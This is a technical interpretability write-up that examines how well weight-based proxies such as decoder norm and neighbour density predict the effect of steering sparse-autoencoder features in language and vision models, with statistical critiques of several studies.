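| Measure of the effect | Correlation with the proxy |
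|---|---|
| KL divergence per unit of displacement | 0.328 |
| KL divergence | 0.295 |
| Size of the change in the top token's probability | 0.232 |
| Whether the top token changed | 0.100 |

Keeping the sign of the probability change would have lowered the third correlation to 0.022, because ablation raised the top token's probability in 46% of the measurements. The fourth correlation may be low partly because the top token changed in only 2% to 11% of cases, which leaves little variation to predict.

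### Features that never reach the threshold

Some researchers score a feature by how strongly they must steer it to produce a set change in the output. If the largest coefficient they test isn't enough, the score is censored, meaning they know only that it is above that coefficient. This happens in the refusal study by Khan and colleagues, where the coefficients stop at 20.

Leaving out the censored features can make a good proxy look weak. Suppose a proxy ranks six features from strongest to weakest, and the coefficients they need are 5, 10, 8, 30, 25 and 40. The Spearman correlation is −0.89. A negative correlation is good here because stronger features need smaller coefficients. If the grid stops at 20, only the first three features get a score, and the correlation among them is −0.5. Keeping all six features and giving the last three a tied rank at the bottom yields a correlation of −0.88.

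Tied ranks work well here because the proxy separates the features that reach the threshold from those that don't, but they can't measure whether the proxy orders the censored features correctly. If most of the sample is censored, the correlation mainly measures whether the proxy predicts that a feature will reach the threshold. A study should therefore report the number of censored features alongside the correlation.

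### How precise is the correlation?

For n independent features, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√(n − 3), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way.

| Features | Standard error | 95% interval around zero |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.192 | ±0.38 |
| 100 | 0.102 | ±0.20 |
| 300 | 0.058 | ±0.11 |
| 2,700 | 0.019 | ±0.04 |

With 300 features, the estimated correlation can easily be 0.1 when the true correlation is zero. If two correlations each come from a separate sample of 300, the standard error of their difference is about 0.08, so they need to differ by about 0.16 to be clearly distinct. Noël's proxy had correlations of 0.358, 0.339, 0.031 and 0.145 at four increasingly deep layers, with 300 features at each. The evidence that it works better at the two shallower layers is strong, but the rise from 0.031 to 0.145 could be chance. Near-duplicate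 features make the uncertainty larger than calculated here, because two copies of one feature aren't two independent observations.

A permutation test checks the correlation without assuming a particular distribution. The researcher shuffles the proxy values among the features, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a correlation at least as strong as the real one. Shuffling only among features with similar firing frequencies tests whether the proxy predicts anything that frequency doesn't.

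Noël measured the share of an ablation's effect that remained three tokens later. Across four layers, it fell from 0.384 to 0.360, 0.078 and then 0.021. Four values can be ordered in 24 ways, only one of which decreases throughout, so the p-value for the predicted order is 1/24, or 0.042. The drop is large, but four layers provide little evidence about its pattern.

Researchers combine several proxies with a regression, which they test on features that weren't used to fit it. Duan splits 300 features into five groups of 60, fits the regression on four groups and predicts the fifth, then repeats this until every group has been predicted once. He uses ridge regression, which penalises large weights to make the fit less sensitive to quirks of the sample. Near-duplicate features can also inflate the test score if one copy is in the training groups and the other is in the test group.

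Good ranking on held-out features doesn't guarantee good numerical predictions. In one of Duan's tests on GPT-2-small, a regression with 29 predictors predicted how consistent a feature's effect is across contexts, after removing differences related to effect size and activation. The rank correlation was 0.585, but R² was −91.8, meaning the squared errors were about 93 times as large as those from always predicting the average. A few extreme predictions probably caused this, because leaving out the seven predictors based on activation strength raised R² to 0.41 and lowered the rank correlation only to 0.555.

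### Controlling for displacement and activation

A proxy may predict effects only because it predicts displacement. Dividing each effect by its displacement is one way to check this, and it can change a study's conclusion. Noël compared the rarest tenth of features in a trained dictionary with equally rare features in an untrained one with random weights. The typical ratio of trained to untrained KL divergence was 0.68, so the trained features appeared weaker. After division by displacement, the ratio was 1.69, and they appeared stronger. Both results were statistically significant, although the groups contained only 40 and 35 features.

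Dividing by displacement once may not fully correct for it. For small edits, KL divergence grows with the square of displacement, so one factor of displacement remains after the division. If that relationship holds here, dividing by the square would raise the ratio further.

Partial correlation is an alternative that doesn't require knowing how effect grows with displacement, although it does assume straight-line relations, or straight-line relations between ranks if one uses Spearman. If the proxy, the effect and the displacement are x, y and z, the correlation between x and y after controlling for z is

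(r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

If the proxy has a correlation of 0.4 with the effect, and both have a correlation of 0.6 with displacement, then the partial correlation controlling for displacement is (0.4 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.06. Displacement therefore accounts for almost all of the proxy's correlation with the effect. The same formula works for other controls, such as average activation.

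The formula can't test decoder norm as a proxy for the effect of steering with a fixed coefficient, because norm and displacement are then proportional, so r_xz is 1 and the denominator is zero.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues made such adjustments in their multiple-choice audit. They looked for features whose activations predicted wrong answers on eight datasets and discarded those that mostly tracked the prompt format, the order of the answers or the topic. From the rest, they kept 55 features whose decoder vectors strongly favoured the correct answer's letter, strongly opposed it, or did each in different contexts. None of these steps involved an intervention, so the audit tests whether a combination of low-compute measures can find features with larger effects than random active ones.

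The team then ablated each feature, set it to its average activation, and raised it by one, two and four standard deviations, using the prompts where it was most active, up to ten per feature. The table gives the average size of the change in the margin, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Tokens changed | Selected features | Random features | Difference | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
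| Question or answer options, pooled | 0.187 | 0.146 | 0.041 (0.014 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.048) |
| Question | 0.158 | 0.135 | 0.023 | 0.008 (−0.001 to 0.017) |
| Answer options | 0.216 | 0.159 | 0.058 | 0.049 (0.014 to 0.084) |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.154 | 0.237 | −0.083 (−0.118 to −0.047) | Not reported |

After adjustment, the selected features still have a clear advantage over random ones only at the answer options. At the last token, the random features had larger effects. The adjustment accounts for edit size, number of tokens, activation frequency, the original margin and several other variables. The median edit was smaller for selected features than for random ones, so larger edits can't easily explain why the selected features' advantage shrank.

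Nourbakhsh and colleagues measure edit size by dividing the change in activation by the feature's standard deviation, and they acknowledge that this leaves out decoder norm. The omission should matter little here, because McDougall and colleagues trained these dictionaries with decoder vectors of length 1. Dividing by the standard deviation is a bigger problem, because raising any feature by one standard deviation counts as the same size of edit. If one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another has 20, the second edit produces ten times the displacement. The adjusted result therefore doesn't rule out an advantage from displacement.

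Selected features also corrected more wrong answers when the team edited the question or the options, but corrections were rare, at 0.189% of initially wrong cases against 0.058% for random features. The higher rate comes from 35 corrections on 14 combinations of feature and prompt. Effects did not grow in proportion to the edit. Increasing the edit from one to four standard deviations raised the average margin change for selected features from 0.164 to 0.268, and the change grew steadily with strength in only 52% of cases.

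### Selection traps

Choosing features by their measured effect before testing a proxy can raise or lower the measured correlation. If proxy and effect are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, keeping only the 10% of features with the largest effects and the 10% with the smallest raises the correlation to about 0.72. Keeping only the top 10% lowers it to about 0.23. A collection of features already known to steer well resembles this top 10%, so a proxy that correlates weakly with effect there may still be useful for searching the whole dictionary.

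A narrow range of proxy values also weakens the correlation. In three of Duan's samples, decoder norm doesn't vary at all. Matching features on another property can also narrow the range, though less severely. If decoder norm is related to activation frequency, for instance, a sample of equally frequent features will vary less in norm than the dictionary does. Reporting the proxy's spread in both the sample and the dictionary would let readers detect the problem.

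Testing many proxies and reporting the best creates another bias. For each of three models, Duan tabulates 5,040 correlations, between 28 predictors and 180 outcomes, and the 0.925 for Gemma-2-2B is the strongest for that model. If no predictor were related to any outcome, 5,040 independent tests on 300 features would produce about 250 results below p = 0.05, and the largest correlation would typically be around 0.21. Chance could therefore easily produce a correlation of 0.2, but not one of 0.925. The usual remedy is to choose the proxy using one set of features and estimate its correlation on another.

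### A larger sample from a vision model

Far larger samples are possible when each measurement takes little compute. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) measured 12,000 of the 49,152 features in one dictionary. CLIP is a model that matches images with text. The team gave it a list of 5,000 words and recorded the probability it assigned to each word for a given image. They then set one feature to an activation of 150 on every part of the image and recorded the probabilities again.

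Joseph and colleagues calculate a steerability score by squaring the change in each word's probability, averaging the squares over images and, as their worked example implies, adding them up over words. A feature that moves nearly all the probability to one previously unlikely word scores about 1. If it divides the probability equally between two such words, it scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and with ten words it scores 0.1. They counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.1, which 1,322 features, or 11% of the sample, did. About 100 of these moved almost all the probability to a single word.

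The study didn't test a proxy against the score, although with 12,000 features the standard error of a correlation would be about 0.009. Decoder norm couldn't have served as a proxy, because all the decoder vectors have length 1. Displacement is also nearly the same for every feature as long as the original activations are small compared with 150.

Joseph and colleagues chose a steering strength of 150 because stronger steering made no further difference. The score therefore measures how concentrated the final effect is, not how much steering is needed to reach it. A feature that reaches its final state at 20 can have the same score as one that needs 140. A low score can mean either that the feature does nothing or that it spreads probability over hundreds of words. The score also depends on the word list. One feature promoted "sand", "desert" and "beach" but never settled on a single word,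 and the team suspects that the list didn't contain the right one.

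## How well does decoder norm predict effect size?

In a dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B, Duan found a Spearman correlation of 0.727 between decoder norm and effect size across 300 features. But he steered with raw decoder vectors at a fixed coefficient, so features with longer vectors were steered proportionally harder. This alone could produce a correlation of about 0.7, even if the model were no more sensitive to features with long vectors than to the rest.

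### Duan's experiment

Duan wanted to predict the side effects of steering and recorded effect size as one of several outcomes. For each of four pretrained models, including Llama, he cut Wikipedia articles into 2,048 contexts of 48 tokens and sampled 300 features from a published SAE. He added each feature's decoder vector to the residual stream at the last token, with a coefficient of 1, and compared the logits with those of the unsteered model. He averaged each feature's effect over 48 contexts.

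The predictors were calculated before any steering. Those based on the weights include the norms of the encoder and decoder vectors and the angle between them. Others come from activation statistics and from the vocabulary projection, which is the decoder vector multiplied by the model's output matrix. The table gives the spread of two of these predictors as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

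| Model | SAE type | Steered point | Spread of decoder norm | Spread of the projection's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | ReLU | Before block 8 | 0.000 | 0.192 |
| Pythia-70M | ReLU | After block 4 | 0.000 | 0.193 |
| Gemma-2-2B | JumpReLU | Layer 12 | 0.000 | 0.193 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TopK | After block 16 | 0.261 | 0.268 |

Decoder norm can be tested only on the Llama dictionary, because it is the only one whose features differ in norm. When every feature has the same norm, the correlation is undefined. Software may still return a number, because rounding errors can make the stored norms differ in the last decimal place, and a rank correlation will rank the features by those differences.

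Llama is also the largest of the four models and the only one with a TopK SAE. So even if norm predicts effect size well in Llama, we can't tell from Duan's study whether it would in another model whose SAE has free norms.

### Which effect does the 0.727 refer to?

Duan's 0.727 for Llama is a correlation between decoder norm and the size of the change in the model's output. The main text calls this outcome "intervention magnitude", but the appendix on Llama calls it "effect L2", which Duan defines as the length of the logit change, averaged over contexts. The outcome can't be displacement, because with a coefficient of 1 the displacement is the decoder norm, and the correlation would be exactly 1. Duan's tables give no corresponding figure for KL divergence.

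With 300 features, the 95% interval around 0.727 runs from about 0.66 to 0.78. Duan repeated the experiment on a dictionary four times as large (128,000 features) for the same model and layer, and the correlation was 0.638. The drop is about two standard errors, so it may be due to chance. It could also mean that norms vary less in the larger dictionary or that sensitivities vary more.

None of Duan's other predictors improved on decoder norm. He fitted regressions and tested them on held-out features, with these results for effect size in Llama:

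| Predictors | Number | Spearman correlation with effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm alone, no regression | 1 | 0.727 |
| Decoder geometry, including norm | 5 | 0.732 |
| Everything except activation strength | 16 | 0.722 |
| Activation strength | 4 | 0.072 |
| Activation frequency | 1 | −0.039 |

A correlation of 0.727 leaves almost half of the variance in ranks unexplained, and adding 15 predictors did not reduce that share. Some of it may come from causal pathways that these predictors don't describe. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a feature can change the next attention layer's queries without favouring any recognisable output token.

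Someone who steers with raw vectors could still use a proxy this good to make a shortlist. If the logarithms of norm and effect are roughly jointly normal, the 10% of features with the longest vectors should include about half of the 10% with the largest effects. A random 10% would include a tenth of them. But the shortlist is little help in deciding which features are worth steering, because a larger coefficient can compensate for a short vector.

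### How much of the correlation comes from displacement?

The first-order account predicts a correlation of a/√(a² + b²) between log-norm and log-effect, where a is the spread of log-norm and b that of log-sensitivity, provided the two are unrelated. Duan's figures give a value of about 0.26 for a. He doesn't report b. If we assume that it is 0.25, we get

0.26 / √(0.26² + 0.25²) = 0.26 / 0.361 = 0.72

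This is a Pearson correlation. For jointly normal data, it corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.70, which lies within the interval around Duan's result. So the whole correlation could arise because longer vectors make larger pushes.

The agreement with 0.727 isn't evidence that norm and sensitivity are unrelated, because I chose 0.25 without measuring it.

 

If norm and sensitivity have a correlation of r, the formula becomes (a + r·b) / √(a² + b² + 2·r·a·b), and quite different combinations of b and r give the same answer:

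| Assumed spread of log-sensitivity (b) | Assumed correlation of norm with sensitivity (r) | Expected correlation of norm with effect | Implied spread of log-effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.3 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 0.37 | +0.3 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

The model could therefore be less sensitive, equally sensitive or more sensitive to features with long vectors. Knowing the spread of effect sizes in Llama would help distinguish these cases. A better test would be to divide each feature's effect by its norm and correlate the result with the norm. Duan's repository doesn't include his result files, but anyone can regenerate them with his scripts.

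His other three dictionaries give some indication of b, because any spread in effect size there is a spread in sensitivity. The p-values from Duan's comparisons of small groups of features imply a spread of about 20% of the mean in GPT-2-small and about 15% to 17% in Pythia-70M. These estimates are crude because they assume roughly normal data and Duan had left out features with extreme predicted effects. If b were 0.20 in Llama and sensitivity were unrelated to norm, the expected correlation would be 0.79, slightly higher than the one he found.

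The same calculation for Gemma-2-2B gives a suspiciously small spread of about 3%, possibly because of rounding. If the stream at Duan's layer is about as long as the average of 772 that *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* measured in this model, his push changed it by about 0.13%. A common 16-bit number format has rounding errors of up to 0.4%. If Duan used that format, much of the measured logit change could be numerical noise, which would have a similar length for every feature.

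The length of the vocabulary projection equals the decoder norm times the sensitivity of the direct path from the steered layer to the logits, ignoring all later layers. In the three dictionaries with equal norms, this direct sensitivity has a spread of about 0.19. In Llama, the projection's length has a spread of 0.268, barely more than the norm's 0.261. Either direct sensitivity varies very little in Llama, with a spread of about 0.06, or longer vectors tend to have lower direct sensitivity. A spread of 0.19, as in the other dictionaries, would require a correlation of about −0.33 between norm and direct sensitivity. Neither possibility suggests that long vectors point in especially sensitive directions, although the later layers could change this.

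Noise from the choice of contexts probably accounts for little of b. In Duan's group comparisons, the length of the logit change varied most across contexts in Gemma, by about 45% of the mean. If it varied as much in Llama, averaging over 48 contexts would leave an error of about 6.5%, much smaller than a spread of 25%.

### Norms and push sizes in Llama dictionaries

Presa and Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, used a Llama Scope dictionary of 131,072 features, one layer earlier than Duan's, to steer the instruction-tuned version of the model towards emotions and literary styles. Among 40 features, nearly all of them hand-picked, decoder norms ranged from 0.87 to 2.14. With a raw coefficient of 10, the pushes would therefore range from 8.7 to 21.4.

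Presa and Oliveira avoid this difference by dividing each decoder vector by its norm. They needed displacements of 8 to 14 to steer their twelve main emotion features in Llama. If norms in Duan's dictionary are similar, he measured his correlation at displacements mostly between 1 and 2, several times smaller than those that visibly changed the text in Presa and Oliveira's study. At larger displacements, the logits may no longer change in proportion to the displacement.

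The twelve emotion features have a narrower range of norms, from 1.17 to 1.65. If the norms were evenly spread, their standard deviation would be about 10% of the mean. With b still at 0.25, the expected correlation between norm and effect would fall from 0.72 to about 0.37. A proxy that works on a random sample may therefore be much less useful for choosing among features already selected for steering.

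In Gemma-2-9B, Presa and Oliveira needed displacements of 200 to 1,200. They attribute the gap between the models mainly to their SAEs' norm conventions, since Gemma's decoder vectors all have length 1. But their formula removes the norm before steering, so the convention can't affect the displacement. Even if it could, norms between 0.87 and 2.14 would be far too small to explain the gap. A more likely cause is the length of the residual stream vectors. In *Steering grids*, these were 22 times as long in the smaller Gemma-2-2B as in Llama-3.1-8B.

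### Has anyone tested a whole dictionary?

A search of arXiv preprints on language, protein and single-cell models found no other study that correlates decoder norm with effect size, either in a sample or across a whole dictionary. The search didn't cover vision models or work published elsewhere. The CLIP study by Joseph and colleagues can't be used to test the correlation, because its decoder vectors all have length 1.

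The closest experiment is on Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene-activity data from about 100 million cells, with genes in place of words. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated every feature in one dictionary that was active at least 0.1% of the time, which was 4,065 of the 4,608. He used 20 cells per feature and counted how many features in three later layers changed consistently by more than half a standard deviation. The median ablation changed 284 features and the largest number changed was 2,138, while eight ablations changed none. The experiment took 17.7 hours on a laptop, because he computed the unedited model's activations once and reused them.

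Kendiukhov doesn't report a correlation between decoder norm and effect size. Norm alone might predict little here, since the displacement from ablating a feature also depends on the feature's activation. His outcome measures how widely an edit spreads inside the model rather than how much it changes the output. But he has released the SAE weights and the results, so if the norms in this dictionary vary, someone could compute the correlation without repeating the ablations.

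He did test another possible predictor, whether a feature has a biological label. Of the 20 features with the most downstream connections, 12 (60%) had a label. The rate among all the features he ablated was similar, at 54%, so labels helped little in finding the most connected ones.

### Steering every feature with the same length

In a workshop paper, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with and without a penalty on the squared weights. They kept every decoder vector at length 1 and steered with a coefficient of 5, so every feature in both dictionaries got a displacement of 5. Because decoder norm didn't vary, it can't explain differences in steering success, and the experiment can't show whether norm predicts effect size.

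The study also does not measure effect size. One language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and another rated from 1 to 5 whether steering had changed how the text related to that explanation. A score of 3 meant no difference, and Jedryszek and Crook counted scores of 4 or 5 as successes. Steering succeeded in 6.3% of completions without the weight penalty (57 of 900) and 13.0% with it (72 of 555).

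The denominators differ because only 185 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE received a valid explanation, while all 300 from the other SAE did. If we count the missing completions as failures, the success rate with the penalty falls to 72 of 900, or 8.0%, and the difference could easily be chance. The penalty also left only 1,699 features alive, compared with 16,384 without it. Jedryszek and Crook think that steering improved mainly because training removed weak and redundant features. That would be an effect of which directions survive, with displacement held constant. However, they didn't compare the penalised SAE with an ordinary one of the same effective size.

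A weight penalty could make decoder norm more meaningful if training did not constrain the norm. A penalty on the squared weights would favour the rescaled version of a ReLU feature whose encoder and decoder vectors have equal lengths, so the norm would no longer be arbitrary. Jedryszek and Crook trained some SAEs on images of handwritten digits without constraining the norm, but they ran their steering experiments only on the language-model SAEs, whose norms were constrained.

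They also tried three ways of setting the steering strength. Scaling it to the typical size of the stream's coordinates gave the best average score from the judge, while a fixed strength often produced more completions with a score of 4 or 5. So even when decoder norm wasn't a factor, the best way to set the strength depended on how they scored the result.

### The control that would settle the question

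The most informative next step would be to repeat Duan's Llama experiment with the same features and contexts but different rules for setting the displacement. One version would use unit vectors, as *Steering grids* does, so that every displacement has the same length. The other would scale each displacement to the feature's activations, as Guo and colleagues do with displacements of 1, 2 and 5 times a feature's maximum activation, multiplied by its decoder norm.

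| Steering rule | Displacement | What a correlation with norm would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vector, coefficient 1 | Norm | Longer vectors make larger pushes, lie along more sensitive directions, or both |
| Unit vector, fixed coefficient | The same for every feature | Longer vectors lie along more sensitive directions |
| Multiple of maximum activation | Multiple × maximum activation × norm | Norm predicts effects at strengths related to the feature's normal range |

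With unit vectors, the three scenarios for norm and sensitivity would give correlations of about −0.3, 0 and +0.3. A sample of 300 features is enough to tell them apart. A result near zero would mean that decoder norm only converts coefficients into displacements.

Activation scaling could weaken or reverse the correlation. Suppose one feature has a norm of 1 and a maximum activation of 10, while another has a norm of 2 and a maximum activation of 3. Adding each feature at its maximum activation means adding a vector of length 10 for the first and 6 for the second. The product of norm and maximum activation should then predict effect size better than norm alone.

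Neither version would take much compute, because each forward pass covers only 48 tokens. Steering 300 features in 48 contexts with unit vectors requires 14,400 passes, and the three activation-scaled strengths would add 43,200. Running the unit-vector version at several coefficients, up to the 8 to 14 that Presa and Oliveira used as displacements, would also show whether the correlation holds for displacements large enough to change what the model writes.

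## Do features with close neighbours in the dictionary take less steering?

In the Gemma-2 models, features whose decoder vectors lie close to others tend to respond to smaller steering coefficients. Khan and colleagues found rank correlations as strong as −0.546 when they steered models towards refusing requests. The correlation is weaker in Llama-3.1-8B and has the opposite sign in Qwen3-8B. This closeness, or crowding, can be calculated from the SAE's weights alone, as decoder norm can. Crowding still varies when every decoder vector has length 1, so it can rank features in dictionaries where norm can't.

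### Two measures of crowding

Both measures use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A feature's maximum cosine similarity is its similarity to the closest other decoder vector in the dictionary. Its neighbour density is its average similarity to the 50 closest.

A feature's maximum similarity to its neighbours and its density, the mean similarity over those neighbours, can rank features in opposite orders. A feature with one near-duplicate at 0.9 and 49 other neighbours at 0.1 has a maximum of 0.9 and a density of 0.116. A feature with 50 neighbours at 0.3 has a lower maximum, 0.3, but a higher density, also 0.3.

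Most pairs of decoder vectors are nearly at right angles. Suvorikova and colleagues cite (m − n)/(n(m − 1)) as a lower bound on the average squared cosine between pairs of m unit vectors in n dimensions. For 16,384 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the bound corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.019. Quadrupling the dictionary raises this only to 0.020. But the features that Khan and colleagues selected at layer 20 had an average density of 0.194 in the smaller dictionary and 0.323 in the larger one. High density therefore reflects local clusters rather than a general lack of room. Density values are comparable only within one dictionary.

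Duan uses crowding mainly to predict side effects and measures it by averaging absolute cosine similarities. Khan and colleagues keep the sign, so a feature with a neighbour at −0.9 counts as crowded on Duan's measure but not on theirs.

### Measuring the cost of a refusal

Khan and colleagues scored each feature by the smallest coefficient that raised refusals by 10 percentage points. They took their prompts from SALADBench, a collection of unsafe requests, and steered with coefficients of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. If the refusal rate rises by 4 points at a coefficient of 2, 9 at 3 and 15 at 5, the feature's score is 5. They ignored completions that were very short, repeated one token many times in a row or were very improbable under the unsteered model. At layer 20, this removed about 24% of the completions.

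To choose the features, the team ranked those in each dictionary by how much more often they were active on unsafe prompts than on neutral text, and kept the top 300. They then clamped each of these features, summed the absolute changes in the next-token probabilities, and dropped any feature with a total below 0.01. This left 75 features for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 100 for each other Gemma condition, 113 for Qwen and all 300 for Llama.

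A negative correlation in the table means that crowded features needed less steering. "Responsive" features are those that reached the 10-point threshold.

| Model and layer | Dictionary size | Responsive features | Density and cost, responsive only | Density and cost, all features | Maximum cosine and cost, responsive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 20 | 16,384 | 88 of 100 | −0.288 | −0.206 | −0.299 |
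| Gemma-2-2B, 20 | 65,536 | 89 of 100 | −0.435 | −0.394 | −0.404 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 22 | 16,384 | 73 of 100 | −0.512 | −0.222 | −0.425 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 24 | 16,384 | Unclear | −0.125 | −0.149 | −0.150 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 16,384 | 73 of 75 | −0.546 | −0.523 | −0.490 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 36 | 16,384 | 54 of 100 | −0.327 | −0.258 | −0.409 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 131,072 | 300 of 300 | −0.188 | −0.188 | −0.266 |
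| Llama-3.1-8B, 23 | 131,072 | 300 of 300 | −0.220 | −0.220 | −0.163 |
| Qwen3-8B, 18 | 32,768 | 98 of 113 | About 0.01 | +0.275 | About 0.01 |

All decoder vectors in the Gemma dictionaries have length 1, so differences in how much steering their features take must come from how sensitive the model is to each direction. How close a feature's neighbours are partly predicts this sensitivity.

### How consistent is the pattern?

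The correlation is negative in every Gemma and Llama condition, but its size is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about −0.36 to −0.69 for the strongest result and from −0.08 to −0.47 for layer 20 of the 2B Gemma model. Khan and colleagues suggest that larger models have more geometrically structured features. But layer 20 is about halfway through the 9B model and three quarters of the way through the 2B model, so depth could also explain the difference.

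Khan and colleagues also conclude that the signal weakens towards the output, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the 2B model, the correlation with density is stronger at layer 22 than at layer 20, then almost disappears at layer 24. In Llama, maximum cosine predicts better at the shallower layer, but density predicts slightly better at the deeper one. They exclude layer 24 from their main analysis because steering there often made the text incoherent. They list 54 responsive features for that layer, but the reported p-values fit a sample of about 84.

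At layer 22 of the 2B model, the correlation weakens from −0.512 to −0.222 when the 27 unresponsive features are included. If isolation made features harder to steer, these 27 should have been the most isolated, and including them should have strengthened the correlation or left it about the same. A rough calculation from these correlations suggests that the 27 were about as crowded as the responsive features. At layer 36 of the 9B model and in the wider 2B dictionary, the unresponsive features do seem to have been less crowded, by about 10 percentile points on average.

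Qwen is a clearer exception. Khan and colleagues write in their abstract that geometry predicts whether a Qwen feature is steerable at all. The sign of the correlation means crowded features were less likely to be steerable, the opposite of their hypothesis. The other 98 features show no trend, so to produce a correlation of +0.275, the 15 unresponsive features must have averaged above the 80th percentile of density.

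They attribute the Qwen result to BatchTopK training, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, and to removing certain extreme activations from the training data. BatchTopK can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama SAEs also used it and gave negative correlations.

### Good ranking, poor prediction

Khan and colleagues also tested how well crowding separates easy features, which need a steering amount of 3 or less, from harder ones. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen easy feature gets a better score than a randomly chosen hard one, where chance is 0.5. They then used ridge regression to predict the logarithm of the steering amount from density, maximum cosine and a measure of co-activation, and calculated R² on features left out of the fit. Both tests exclude the unresponsive features.

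| Model and layer | AUROC | Cross-validated R² | Square of the density correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 20 (16,384 features) | 0.610 | 0.068 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 20 (65,536 features) | 0.686 | −0.005 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 22 | 0.736 | 0.047 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 0.822 | 0.025 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 36 | 0.723 | −0.698 | 0.11 |

A regression can have a perfect AUROC and a negative R², because AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, while R² depends on their size. Suppose four features take 2, 3, 5 and 5 units of steering, and a regression predicts 1, 1, 8 and 8. It ranks both easy features below both hard ones, so its AUROC is 1. Its squared errors add up to 23, compared with 6.75 for always predicting the average of 3.75, so its R² is 1 − 23/6.75, or about −2.4.

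Even a well-fitted regression would explain only a modest share of the variance. The last column gives a rough idea of how much, because a straight-line relationship with correlation r explains r² of the variance. The regression does about this well in the first row and much worse in the others.

Khan and colleagues suggest that the coarse coefficient grid may explain the drop from 0.30 to 0.025 in the 9B model. At layer 20 of the 2B model, 23 features needed a steering coefficient of 2, 39 needed 3, 25 needed 5, and one needed 10. If the true values were spread evenly between grid points on a logarithmic scale, rounding them up to the next grid point would account for about 18% of the variance in the recorded values. That is too little to explain the drop, if the 9B model's values were spread similarly.

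The choice of predictors probably contributes. Density overlaps heavily with maximum cosine, and dropping maximum cosine from the regression at layer 22 raises R² from 0.047 to 0.109. The co-activation measure is zero for 59 of the 75 features at layer 20 of the 9B model, so its weight in the regression depends on the other 16. With such small samples, a few badly predicted features can also push R² below zero.

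Crowding helps little in choosing a coefficient. At layer 20 of the 2B model, a starting coefficient of 3, regardless of crowding, is within one grid step of the right value for 87 of the 88 responsive features. Crowding is more useful for deciding which features to test first.

Density compares well with a small steering experiment as a predictor of how much steering a feature needs. In the wider 2B dictionary, Khan and colleagues used the change in refusal rate at a coefficient of 1 as the predictor. Its correlation with the steering needed was −0.339, compared with −0.435 for density. With 89 features, the difference could be chance, but density doesn't require the 100 completions per feature that the steering experiment does.

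### Selection, grid and classifier

These correlations apply to features that had already passed a steering test. This test, the second selection stage, removed features with little effect on the next token, so the study can't show whether crowding would find strong features in a whole dictionary. Anyone reproducing the procedure would also need one round of steered passes before crowding became useful. The second stage removed nothing in Llama, where the correlations are among the weakest.

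The 59 features with zero co-activation at layer 20 of the 9B model were never active on 99 unsafe prompts from the same pool that the team used to select features. A feature that is never active on unsafe prompts can't be more active on them than on neutral text, and Khan and colleagues don't explain how such features reached the top 300 in the first stage. Either few features had a positive score or the two steps measured activity differently. It is therefore unclear whether most of the features in this condition, which had the strongest correlation, have anything to do with unsafe requests, apart from their effect when steered.

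The size of the steering vector is also uncertain. According to the paper's formula, a coefficient of 3 adds a vector of length 3 in the Gemma models, far less than the displacements of 200 or more that Presa and Oliveira needed in Gemma-2-9B. Khan and colleagues also write that the length of the residual stream, about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, scales the force of a coefficient, but their formula has no such factor. Their code may multiply the coefficient by a constant for each layer. This wouldn't change the ranking of features within a layer, but it would make the amount of steering needed at different layers hard to compare. A multiplier that differed between features would also affect the ranking within a layer.

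The grid limits precision more than ranking. Ties as heavy as those at layer 20 of the 2B model would lower a perfect rank correlation to about 0.93. The choice of threshold seems to matter little, since Khan and colleagues report stable correlations for thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20 points.

The refusal classifier looks for phrases such as "I cannot". In a sample of 160 completions, it caught 46 of the 80 refusals that an independent judge identified (57.5%) and wrongly flagged one other answer. It mostly missed answers that decline without a standard phrase. Khan and colleagues argue that these errors make the relationship look weaker than it is, which would be right if the errors were unrelated to crowding. But if crowded features tend to produce stock refusals and isolated ones a polite change of subject, the classifier would make isolated features appear to need more steering even when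 both kinds changed the model's behaviour equally. Rescoring the saved completions with a better judge would test this without new steering.

### Does steering recruit the neighbours?

Khan and colleagues propose that a feature with many close neighbours should need less steering if those neighbours also promote refusal, because steering the feature also moves the residual stream in their directions. For example, if two decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 3 units of one moves the residual stream by 1.2 units in the direction of the other.

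But the model receives only h + c·d, and its later computation doesn't use the rest of the dictionary. Deleting all of a feature's neighbours from the SAE would therefore leave the steered output exactly the same, even though the feature would now count as isolated. The 1.2 units are the part of the original 3 units that points towards the neighbour, not an extra push.

A weaker version of the argument may still hold. The neighbours may represent directions that later layers use, and a feature close to many of them may lie in a region of activation space that the output is sensitive to. Crowding would then indicate directional sensitivity without causing it. An SAE might have many features in such a region because the model's activations vary there in many distinguishable ways.

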